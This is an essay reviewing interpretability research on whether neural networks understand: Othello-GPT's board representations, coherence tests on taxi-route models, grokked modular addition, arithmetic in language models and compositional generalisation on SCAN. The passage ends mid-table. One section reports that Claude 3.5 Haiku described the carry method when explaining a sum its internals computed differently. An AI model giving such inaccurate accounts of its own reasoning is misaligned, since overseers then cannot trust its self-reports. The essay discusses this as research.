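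Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello games. They gave it no rules and no board. Its vocabulary was 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square a player can move to, which did not indicate which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version learned from championship games and made illegal predictions 5% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from training, but the network's error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

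They then tried to decode the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares in the trained network, but on about a quarter in the untrained one. So these probes could not find the board in random weights, although a flexible enough mapping can find almost anything there.

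Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes also work when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. With these labels, the probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Storing the board this way makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

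The network's representation of the board also passes the causal test. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which cannot have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them recovered the board layout.

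### Many small rules

A person would reconstruct the position by updating the board from the opening, one move at a time, which can take 60 steps. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must use another method. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, describes part of it. One rule in the early layers is roughly that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

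The network seems to find legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, a group of patterns that permit the same move. Such neurons in just three layers covered three quarters of all patterns. The researchers thought it most likely that Othello-GPT has only a collection of independent rules of thumb, but they could not rule out that it also has a succinct algorithm.

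The Othello network may not need its representation of the board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the whole board became decodable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder methods may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions in the right way, which suggests that the network uses both the board representation and cruder methods.

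Some readers of the 2024 report questioned its contrast between a collection of local rules and an algorithm. One pointed out that a standard circuit for adding numbers also consists of many simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks one square after another, and if a computer ran all these checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated tests. On this view, we should ask whether a short description can generate the whole set of rules. Nobody has shown whether one can for Othello-GPT.

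Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that shallow heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model (others have found collections of heuristics in arithmetic, for example). They therefore prefer to ask which mechanisms handle a particular task. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the mechanisms together form a consistent picture. Researchers can test that without looking inside the network.

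### A map with impossible streets

A model can make legal moves almost all the time without knowing anything about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that always chooses a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

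They therefore propose two tests that look at longer continuations instead of single moves. Let q(s) be the position that a sequence of moves s leads to, and let L(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after s. In practice, they counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every step in it a probability above 1%. A model that has recovered the domain should satisfy two conditions:

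- Compression: if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂).
- Distinction: if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) and L(s₂) differ where the real options differ.

The random Connect Four model accepts the same continuations after every sequence, so it meets the first condition trivially but fails the second.

A town with three junctions is enough to show how the tests work. Junctions A, B and C lie along one road, in that order from south to north. The road is one-way northbound from A to B and two-way between B and C.

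| Junction | Legal move | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | north | B |
| B | north | C |
| C | south | B |

From A, both "north" and "north, north, south" lead to B, where the only legal move is north. A model fails the compression test if it accepts "north" after the short route but "south" after the long one, because its map would need a street south from B that exists only for drivers who have already been to C.

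The distinction test can compare a driver who is still at A with one who has gone north once to B. Both can only go north next, so a single move can't show whether the model distinguishes the two junctions. But "north, north" is legal from A and illegal from B, because the second move from B would run off the end of the road. The model should accept this sequence from A and reject it from B.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. The training routes were either shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), or random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

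| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, as every model made some mistakes. All three models had learned the map by the usual standards, but the two trained on shortest paths did badly on both new tests. Even the model trained on random walks failed half of the compression tests.

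The compression test is strict. The experimenters sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other route. The random-walk model scored 100% when they tested only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared in later turns. The shortest-path models were trained only on shortest routes, so they could have given a legal but roundabout turn less than 1% probability for that reason alone.

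To make the inconsistencies visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept every junction in its real place and added a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. However, the method assumes that the model puts the junctions in their real places, so a consistent but distorted map could also look inconsistent.

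Incoherence caused practical problems for some of the models. When the experimenters replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of turns replaced, it was 8%. So whatever the reason for this model's low scores, it could not reliably produce valid routes after detours. But the random-walk model, the one with the impossible streets, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, so its map was good enough for detours despite being incoherent.

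On the same tests, Othello-GPT trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and found 27% of the differences between boards. The version trained on random games scored 98% on compression and found 100% of the differences. Millière and Buckner cite the taxi study and the 2024 report on heuristics as evidence that Othello-GPT has no single, globally consistent algorithm for the board. However, the heuristics were found in a network trained on random games, the kind that passed the coherence tests almost perfectly. So it seems a network can behave in a globally coherent way while using a patchwork of rules internally.

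Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases. This is another example of a model performing a task accurately without treating equivalent situations consistently, though current models are far more capable and might do better.

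### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets' orbits are ellipses, which let him predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many things besides orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar step in a transformer with 109 million weights. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of further positions explained more than 99.99% of their variance.

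The researchers gave the model a new task with few examples and examined its answers for the remaining cases. A model that uses Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for two situations with similar masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers constructed 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

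A more concrete test used force. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force given for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples and got five formulas. The second was

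F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

In this formula, and in two of the others, the distance between the planet and the sun makes no difference at all.

The task may have been unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model given only positions can hardly infer the mass. The researchers partly allowed for this. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. For the simulated systems, they included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, so the model only had to find the effect of distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but its implied law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

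The five formulas are weaker evidence. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and each sample consisted of 1,000 random points from the same test set, so the model probably did not use five different laws. More likely, no short formula fitted its predictions well, and small differences between the samples changed which formula the regression returned. As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the procedure on a simple method that predicted forces from the most similar known cases, and recovered Newton's law all five times. But they gave this method the true masses, positions and velocities, whereas the transformer had to infer what it could from the orbits.

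Even so, the model did not acquire a concept of gravitational force that it could apply when the task called for one. It's less clear that the model failed to understand orbits. Predicting positions requires only the geometry, and the researchers generated their training data by solving Kepler's equation. If training gives internal states their functions, the function of these states was to track where planets go next. Nothing in training rewarded the model for representing forces.

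Knowing Newton's law does not guarantee success either. Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have stated the law if asked.

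The same study's Othello results fit this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. In other new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. The networks seem to have learned the distinctions that mattered most for predicting a move.

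Those distinctions were useful beyond the original task, however. A transformer trained on Othello games could learn to identify which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Yet the trained transformer did no better than the other on the study's general test of whether a network organises new learning around the board. One possible reason is that the general test assigned arbitrary labels to boards, so useful information about a board, such as the number of black discs, was no help. A network could lack a full representation of the board as a unit and still have much of the information a player would want.

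### How coherent is coherent enough?

Othello-GPT has a world model on the minimal definition, because its activations mirror the board and its predictions depend on them. Millière and Buckner describe two stricter criteria. The first is global coherence, which requires that the representations respect all the constraints and equivalences of the domain. The second is that the system can use its model offline, to simulate the results of different actions and plan accordingly.

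There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plans. It would be surprising if the version trained on random games did, since nothing in its training rewarded good moves. But transformers do seem capable of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. If planning is part of understanding, Leela has a better claim to understand chess than Othello-GPT has to understand Othello. But planning may be a separate ability. We would normally say that someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly but never thinks ahead understands the rules, even though she plays badly.

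The argument for requiring global coherence is that without it, we cannot tell where a model's competence ends. Local rules can work on every familiar route and fail once a road is closed, as the shortest-path models did. One reply is that human knowledge is patchy too, and Chen and colleagues note that questions about how coherent and well integrated a model must be also arise for people. Someone may drive around a city for years and still draw a map with two streets running parallel when they actually meet. If this meant that the driver did not understand the city's layout, hardly anyone would understand anything large. Millière and Buckner report a similar reply about reasoning, that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, yet we still say they can reason.

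This reply is a good objection to demanding perfect coherence, but it does not excuse every kind of incoherence. The driver with the bad map would recognise a familiar junction whichever way she had come, whereas the taxi models were weakest on compression, which tests this ability. She can also notice that her map conflicts with what she sees and correct it, but the taxi study did not test whether a model could do this. If someone kept directing people down a street she had just agreed did not exist, we would begin to doubt that she had a map in mind at all.

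It therefore seems better to treat coherence as a matter of degree and to specify the task it is meant to serve. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate world models, takes roughly this approach. It defines long-horizon coherence by whether a chain of predictions remains usable as it gets longer, and measures it by task-relevant performance. In a simulated laboratory, for example, a plan to measure the temperature of a heated substance must put the heating first. By this standard, the random-walk taxi model is fairly coherent for driving but much less so for drawing a street map.

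Recent language models still have trouble keeping a world coherent on their own. *World Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must keep a simulated world running, with earlier events constraining what can happen later. The scores of eight models fell steadily as the experimenters removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight did worst at checking causal relations. This suggests that a model can appear to have a coherent picture of the world partly because its surroundings supply one, for example through an explicit record of the current state.

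Some people would not accept even perfect coherence as sufficient for understanding. A table that lists every possible Othello transcript with its legal continuations would be far too large to build, but it would pass the compression and distinction tests without error. Someone who denies that LOOK-UP understands falling objects is unlikely to say that this table understands Othello.

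## Modular addition: from memorised answers to a rule

A table of Othello games has to store every answer separately, while someone who knows the rules can work out any answer from a few sentences. Several philosophers think understanding consists largely in this ability to get many answers from a little information. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science improves our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as given. For example, Newton's law explains the paths of both planets and falling apples with a single principle. Philip Kitcher, writing in 1981, emphasised the ability to derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument. More recently, Daniel Wilkenfeld has treated understanding as a kind of compression, in which a compact representation lets someone recover a lot of accurate information about a subject.

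If they are right, we should ask whether a network gets its answers from one compact rule or from many stored cases. This is hard to find out for most tasks, but researchers have worked out nearly every step of how a network does modular addition, the kind of addition we do on a clock face.

### Grokking

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again at zero when the total reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a modulus of 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, with no information about numerical order.

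The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that the network had memorised a table of answers. But after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

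### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

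sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is highest when c is correct:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, w is 30 degrees. Nine becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

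sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These values belong to 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The angles add up to 420 degrees, but a full turn changes neither the cosine nor the sine, so subtracting 12 is unnecessary. The score for c = 2 is cos(360°) = 1. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87. The answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by one scores only 0.71, but one that is off by eight scores 0.998. Adding the other circles lowers that answer's score relative to the right one: if all five count equally, the right answer gets 5, the answer that is off by eight gets about 1.4, and the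 one that is off by one gets about −2.

### How the researchers verified it

Untrained networks can pass causal tests if the map between network and algorithm is flexible enough. Nanda and colleagues were less likely to credit their network with an algorithm it didn't use, because they read the algorithm off the network's own weights. The weights that turn the last hidden layer into scores depend almost entirely on ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of five circles. The activations along these directions closely followed the cosine and sine of w(a + b). A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores for all combinations of a, b and c.

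The researchers then replaced parts of the network with the formulas. When they kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer, the network's loss fell by half. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, the network did worse than random guessing. Replacing a mechanism with an approximate description normally reduces accuracy. Here it improved performance, so what the description left out was mostly noise.

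Nanda and colleagues could also use the five circles to check how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised sums without using the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the training sums depended more and more on the circles, but it did no better on unseen sums. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the next few thousand passes, as it lost its memorised answers. The network had already learned the rule before the jump, but the memorised answers had interfered with it.

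Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in training, removed the memorised answers. Memorising and the rule both solve the training sums, but the rule does so with smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights, a rough measure of complexity, fell gradually as the circuit formed and sharply during the final cleanup. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by DeMoss and others that found a similar fall using measures closer to the length of the shortest description of a network. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training sums, the networks learned the unseen sums along with the training sums rather than after a delay.

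So the network compressed its knowledge because the experimenters rewarded small weights. This should not matter on Wilkenfeld's account, as long as the result is a compact representation that yields the right answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that groks the same task from pictures instead of number tokens and also uses periodic features and trigonometric identities.

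### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that similar networks can learn different algorithms from the same sums. If understanding means having the principle behind a set of facts, there may therefore be more than one principle to find. The paper compares an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, using a modulus of 59. Attention moves information between tokens, and the ordinary network can also use it to multiply values from the two inputs. The paper concludes that the ordinary network adds angles, a method called the Clock algorithm, while the constant-attention network uses a different method, called Pizza.

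The Pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between nine and five lies at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.5 for nine and five, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. One and seven have their midpoint at the centre, and so do two and eight, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums apart. Using several circles largely solves this problem. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% for three circles. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained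 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined groups of neurons instead of single ones. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons for a given circle formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and the scores but probably misdescribed the step in between.

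*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the solutions have in common and compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can determine a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle approximately narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles.

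On this description, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy, much as two programs can implement the same search method with different data structures. A unification account therefore has to specify how finely it distinguishes principles. The coarser description seems more suitable for judging understanding, because we would say that two students both understand long multiplication even if they multiply in different orders.

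### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use the modular addition circuit as their main example of principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers. Each tier involves grasping a different kind of connection. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and principled understanding connects facts through a rule.

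Beckmann and Queloz take their example of conceptual understanding from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from the model's middle layer. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and reached its strongest activations only for that bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Such an extreme intervention is weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. The range of inputs that activate the feature is better evidence of conceptual understanding as Beckmann and Queloz define it, because it shows that one internal state represents the same object across many appearances.

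A model reaches the next tier when it links that feature to another one for being in San Francisco, or keeps track of changing facts, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Principled understanding requires more than a large stock of such facts. In Beckmann and Queloz's view, the addition circuit shows principled understanding because it replaces thousands of separate sums with a procedure that relies on true geometric identities and also works for new sums. They call this understanding crystallised, since the circuit no longer changes after training. Finding a new principle during a task would be fluid understanding, which they think is harder for language models.

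Having a compact rule seems to be only one part of understanding. A pocket calculator has a compact and fully general procedure for addition, but few people think it understands anything. It has none of the related abilities, such as recognising when a problem calls for addition. The network also differs from the calculator in that it learned its procedure from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's in, but relying on this difference meets the earlier objection to letting a system's history decide what it understands.

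### How language models add

Language models learn addition alongside everything else, and what they learn is less tidy than what the small transformer learned with a single task and strong pressure to simplify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They traced the answers to a small share of neurons in the middle and late layers, about 200 per layer in Llama3-8B, and found that most of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, one such neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all answers in that range more likely. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Each neuron has a small effect, but together they favour 158.

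To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a proper algorithm nor plain memorisation. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that a cleaner one was replacing them.

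Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about an overlapping set of models. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 7, 27 and 97 share a position on the circle with period 10, so that position gives the last digit. Nine values specify a number's position on the line and all four circles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with activations computed from these nine values, the model added nearly as well as it did with the original activations. They found the same pattern for the sum in later layers and inferred that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm.

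The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 3 is a heuristic if we consider it alone, but it can also be one of many neurons that read a position off the ten-step circle. The same issue came up with Othello-GPT's local rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are part of a wider mechanism, but argue that a proper algorithm would not make mistakes, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right. Errors alone do not settle whether a network uses an algorithm, though, because it can execute one imprecisely, as the Pizza network did with a single circle.

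Claude 3.5 likewise combines several mechanisms when it adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one estimates the sum at roughly 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. The model doesn't need to carry a one, which fits the earlier finding that removing Llama's supposed carry variable barely affects its sums. Yet *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had got the answer, described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

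The school method is correct, and explaining it takes some knowledge of addition, but the model's explanation doesn't describe what it computed. When a pupil explains the method, a teacher can usually take that as evidence of how the pupil did the sum, whereas a language model can explain one method and use another. Anthropic raises the same concern about the reasoning steps Claude writes out, which may be how it reached its answer or a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached.

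Beckmann and Queloz call such a combination a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel with little central control. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for a simpler explanation. A model may contain a good rule and still give a bad answer because cruder mechanisms outweigh it. Correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that a model will be right in unfamiliar cases.

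### Does the circuit understand addition?

There is a strong case that the small transformer has learned the rule for addition modulo 113, but it is much less clear that it understands addition. It has no tokens for numbers above 112 and no way of taking a different modulus as input. Someone who understands how a 12-hour clock works can apply the same idea to the days of the week without seeing thousands of examples. The transformer's method is also rather specialised. It relies on Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind the circles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied how networks learn a wider class of mathematical operations, describes these transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition.

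The training sums also do not determine which token stands for 1 and which for 2, and even the complete table of sums would not. If we double every number and reduce it modulo 113, each correct sum turns into another correct sum. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26. The network has learned how 113 symbols combine, but nothing in its training connected those symbols with quantities, or even with counting. On a unification account, it can still have a principled understanding of that system of symbols. Understanding addition in the ordinary sense also includes knowing, for example, that two apples and three apples make five.

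Language models have at least some of these connections. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for plain sums and for adding months, weekdays and hours. These neurons divide into several parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous on its own. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that models solve word problems by first representing the operation abstractly and then computing the result. But the line and circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found accounted less well for other tasks, including solving x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat a.

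The small transformer has the more compact rule and almost never makes a mistake within its 113 symbols. Llama's method is messier and less reliable, but it applies more broadly. Llama can use it to work out which month comes seven months after August, for example, and this breadth gives it the better claim to understand addition.

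## Invented mini-languages: recombining known parts

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". If a student of English understood only the first sentence, we would suspect she had memorised it as a phrase without knowing what each word contributes. Systematicity is this link between abilities, where anyone who can think that a relates to b can also think that b relates to a. Llama can use addition for months as well as numbers, but a model could apply one idea that widely and still be unable to rearrange the parts of a thought.

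*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn, used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They held that human abilities always come in clusters, so that anyone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. Similarly, someone who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can make the same kind of inference with any other pair of claims. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. In a symbolic system, the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire has the form I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing. A system that can build this formula has everything it needs to build I(b, c, a). In a neural network, the thought is a pattern of activity, which need not have separate parts for Ann, Bill and introducing.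 Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but they thought the symbols, not the network, would then explain the mind's abilities.

The philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed a related condition, the generality constraint, in 1982. To think that a is F, a thinker must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has an idea of, and that b is F, for every object b she can think about. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a hungry number. He treated this ability as part of what it is to have a thought, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn started from an observation about minds and asked what machinery would explain it.

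A system may recombine familiar parts correctly even though it did not have to and nothing in its structure explains why it does. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored them as a list would behave perfectly systematically, but it could just as easily store only three of them, so the list does not explain why none is missing. Most experiments on networks test only whether the behaviour is correct.

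How much such a test demands depends on what the training data left out. Robert Hadley distinguished degrees of systematicity in 1994, and *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) restates the weakest and the strongest. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences only if its training data included every word in every position the word can occupy. A strongly systematic one can understand "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd knows Olav" even if "Mathilde" was never the subject of a sentence or clause in its training data. To count as strongly systematic, it must also have been trained without a good share of the possible pairings of words and positions, since children learn from incomplete data too. Hadley's intermediate degree, quasi-systematicity, adds the ability to handle sentences inside other sentences, but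 only with each word in a familiar position.

### Learning to jump

Nobody can check what a large language model has never seen, because its training text is too vast. Researchers therefore invent small languages and decide exactly which combinations to withhold. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known one, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It consists of commands that a network must translate into actions:

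| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

Researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on 100,000 examples. For one test, the networks saw the other verbs in all kinds of commands during training, such as "walk twice", but saw "jump" only on its own. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" or "walk and jump". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) compares this to a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice". The paper reports that the networks got 100% of commands right when the test commands were a random sample, but only 12.5% in the jump test. They also failed when the test required longer action sequences than those in training.

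Some researchers doubted that SCAN was a good measure. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, and found that success on SCAN did not necessarily carry over. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, pointed out that researchers meant different things by "compositional". They proposed separate tests, including whether a network can handle longer inputs and whether its answer stays the same when a synonym replaces a word, and a network could pass some of these tests and fail others.

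Later systems scored almost perfectly on SCAN, but often with considerable help. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that the successful methods either add training data or make drastic changes to the network that may not work on larger problems. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that scores 99.59% without training on SCAN, but it needs a specification of the grammar. Ordinary transformers that learned from SCAN examples still failed on longer commands and new templates.

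Millière and Buckner describe a similar division in later benchmarks. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at using known words in familiar structures but fail almost completely at building new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Some of this failure may come from the benchmarks. In one of them, transformers improved significantly after researchers removed misleading regularities from the notation for meanings in the training data.

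Variety in the training data matters too. Wold and colleagues used commands with two halves, such as "run twice and jump", and eight verbs. One verb appeared only in the second half during training but always in the first half in the test. They then varied how evenly the verbs in the second half were distributed, as measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of second halves that use verb v. H is 0 if the same verb always appears there and 3 if all eight appear equally often. Three ordinary types of network, including transformers, did better as H rose, even without more training examples. When a single verb always fills the second half, a network can fit the training data without separating the verb from its position. This was an easier test than Hadley's strong systematicity, because the networks had seen the verb in one half of a command. Still, the results show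 that the failures on SCAN don't reveal a fixed limit of neural networks.

### Seven words and four circles

If networks can be systematic but usually aren't, one could train them specifically for it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They also gave people the same task. In one version of the mini-language, the words mean the following (zup's colour is chosen here for illustration):

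| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | a red, green, blue or yellow circle |
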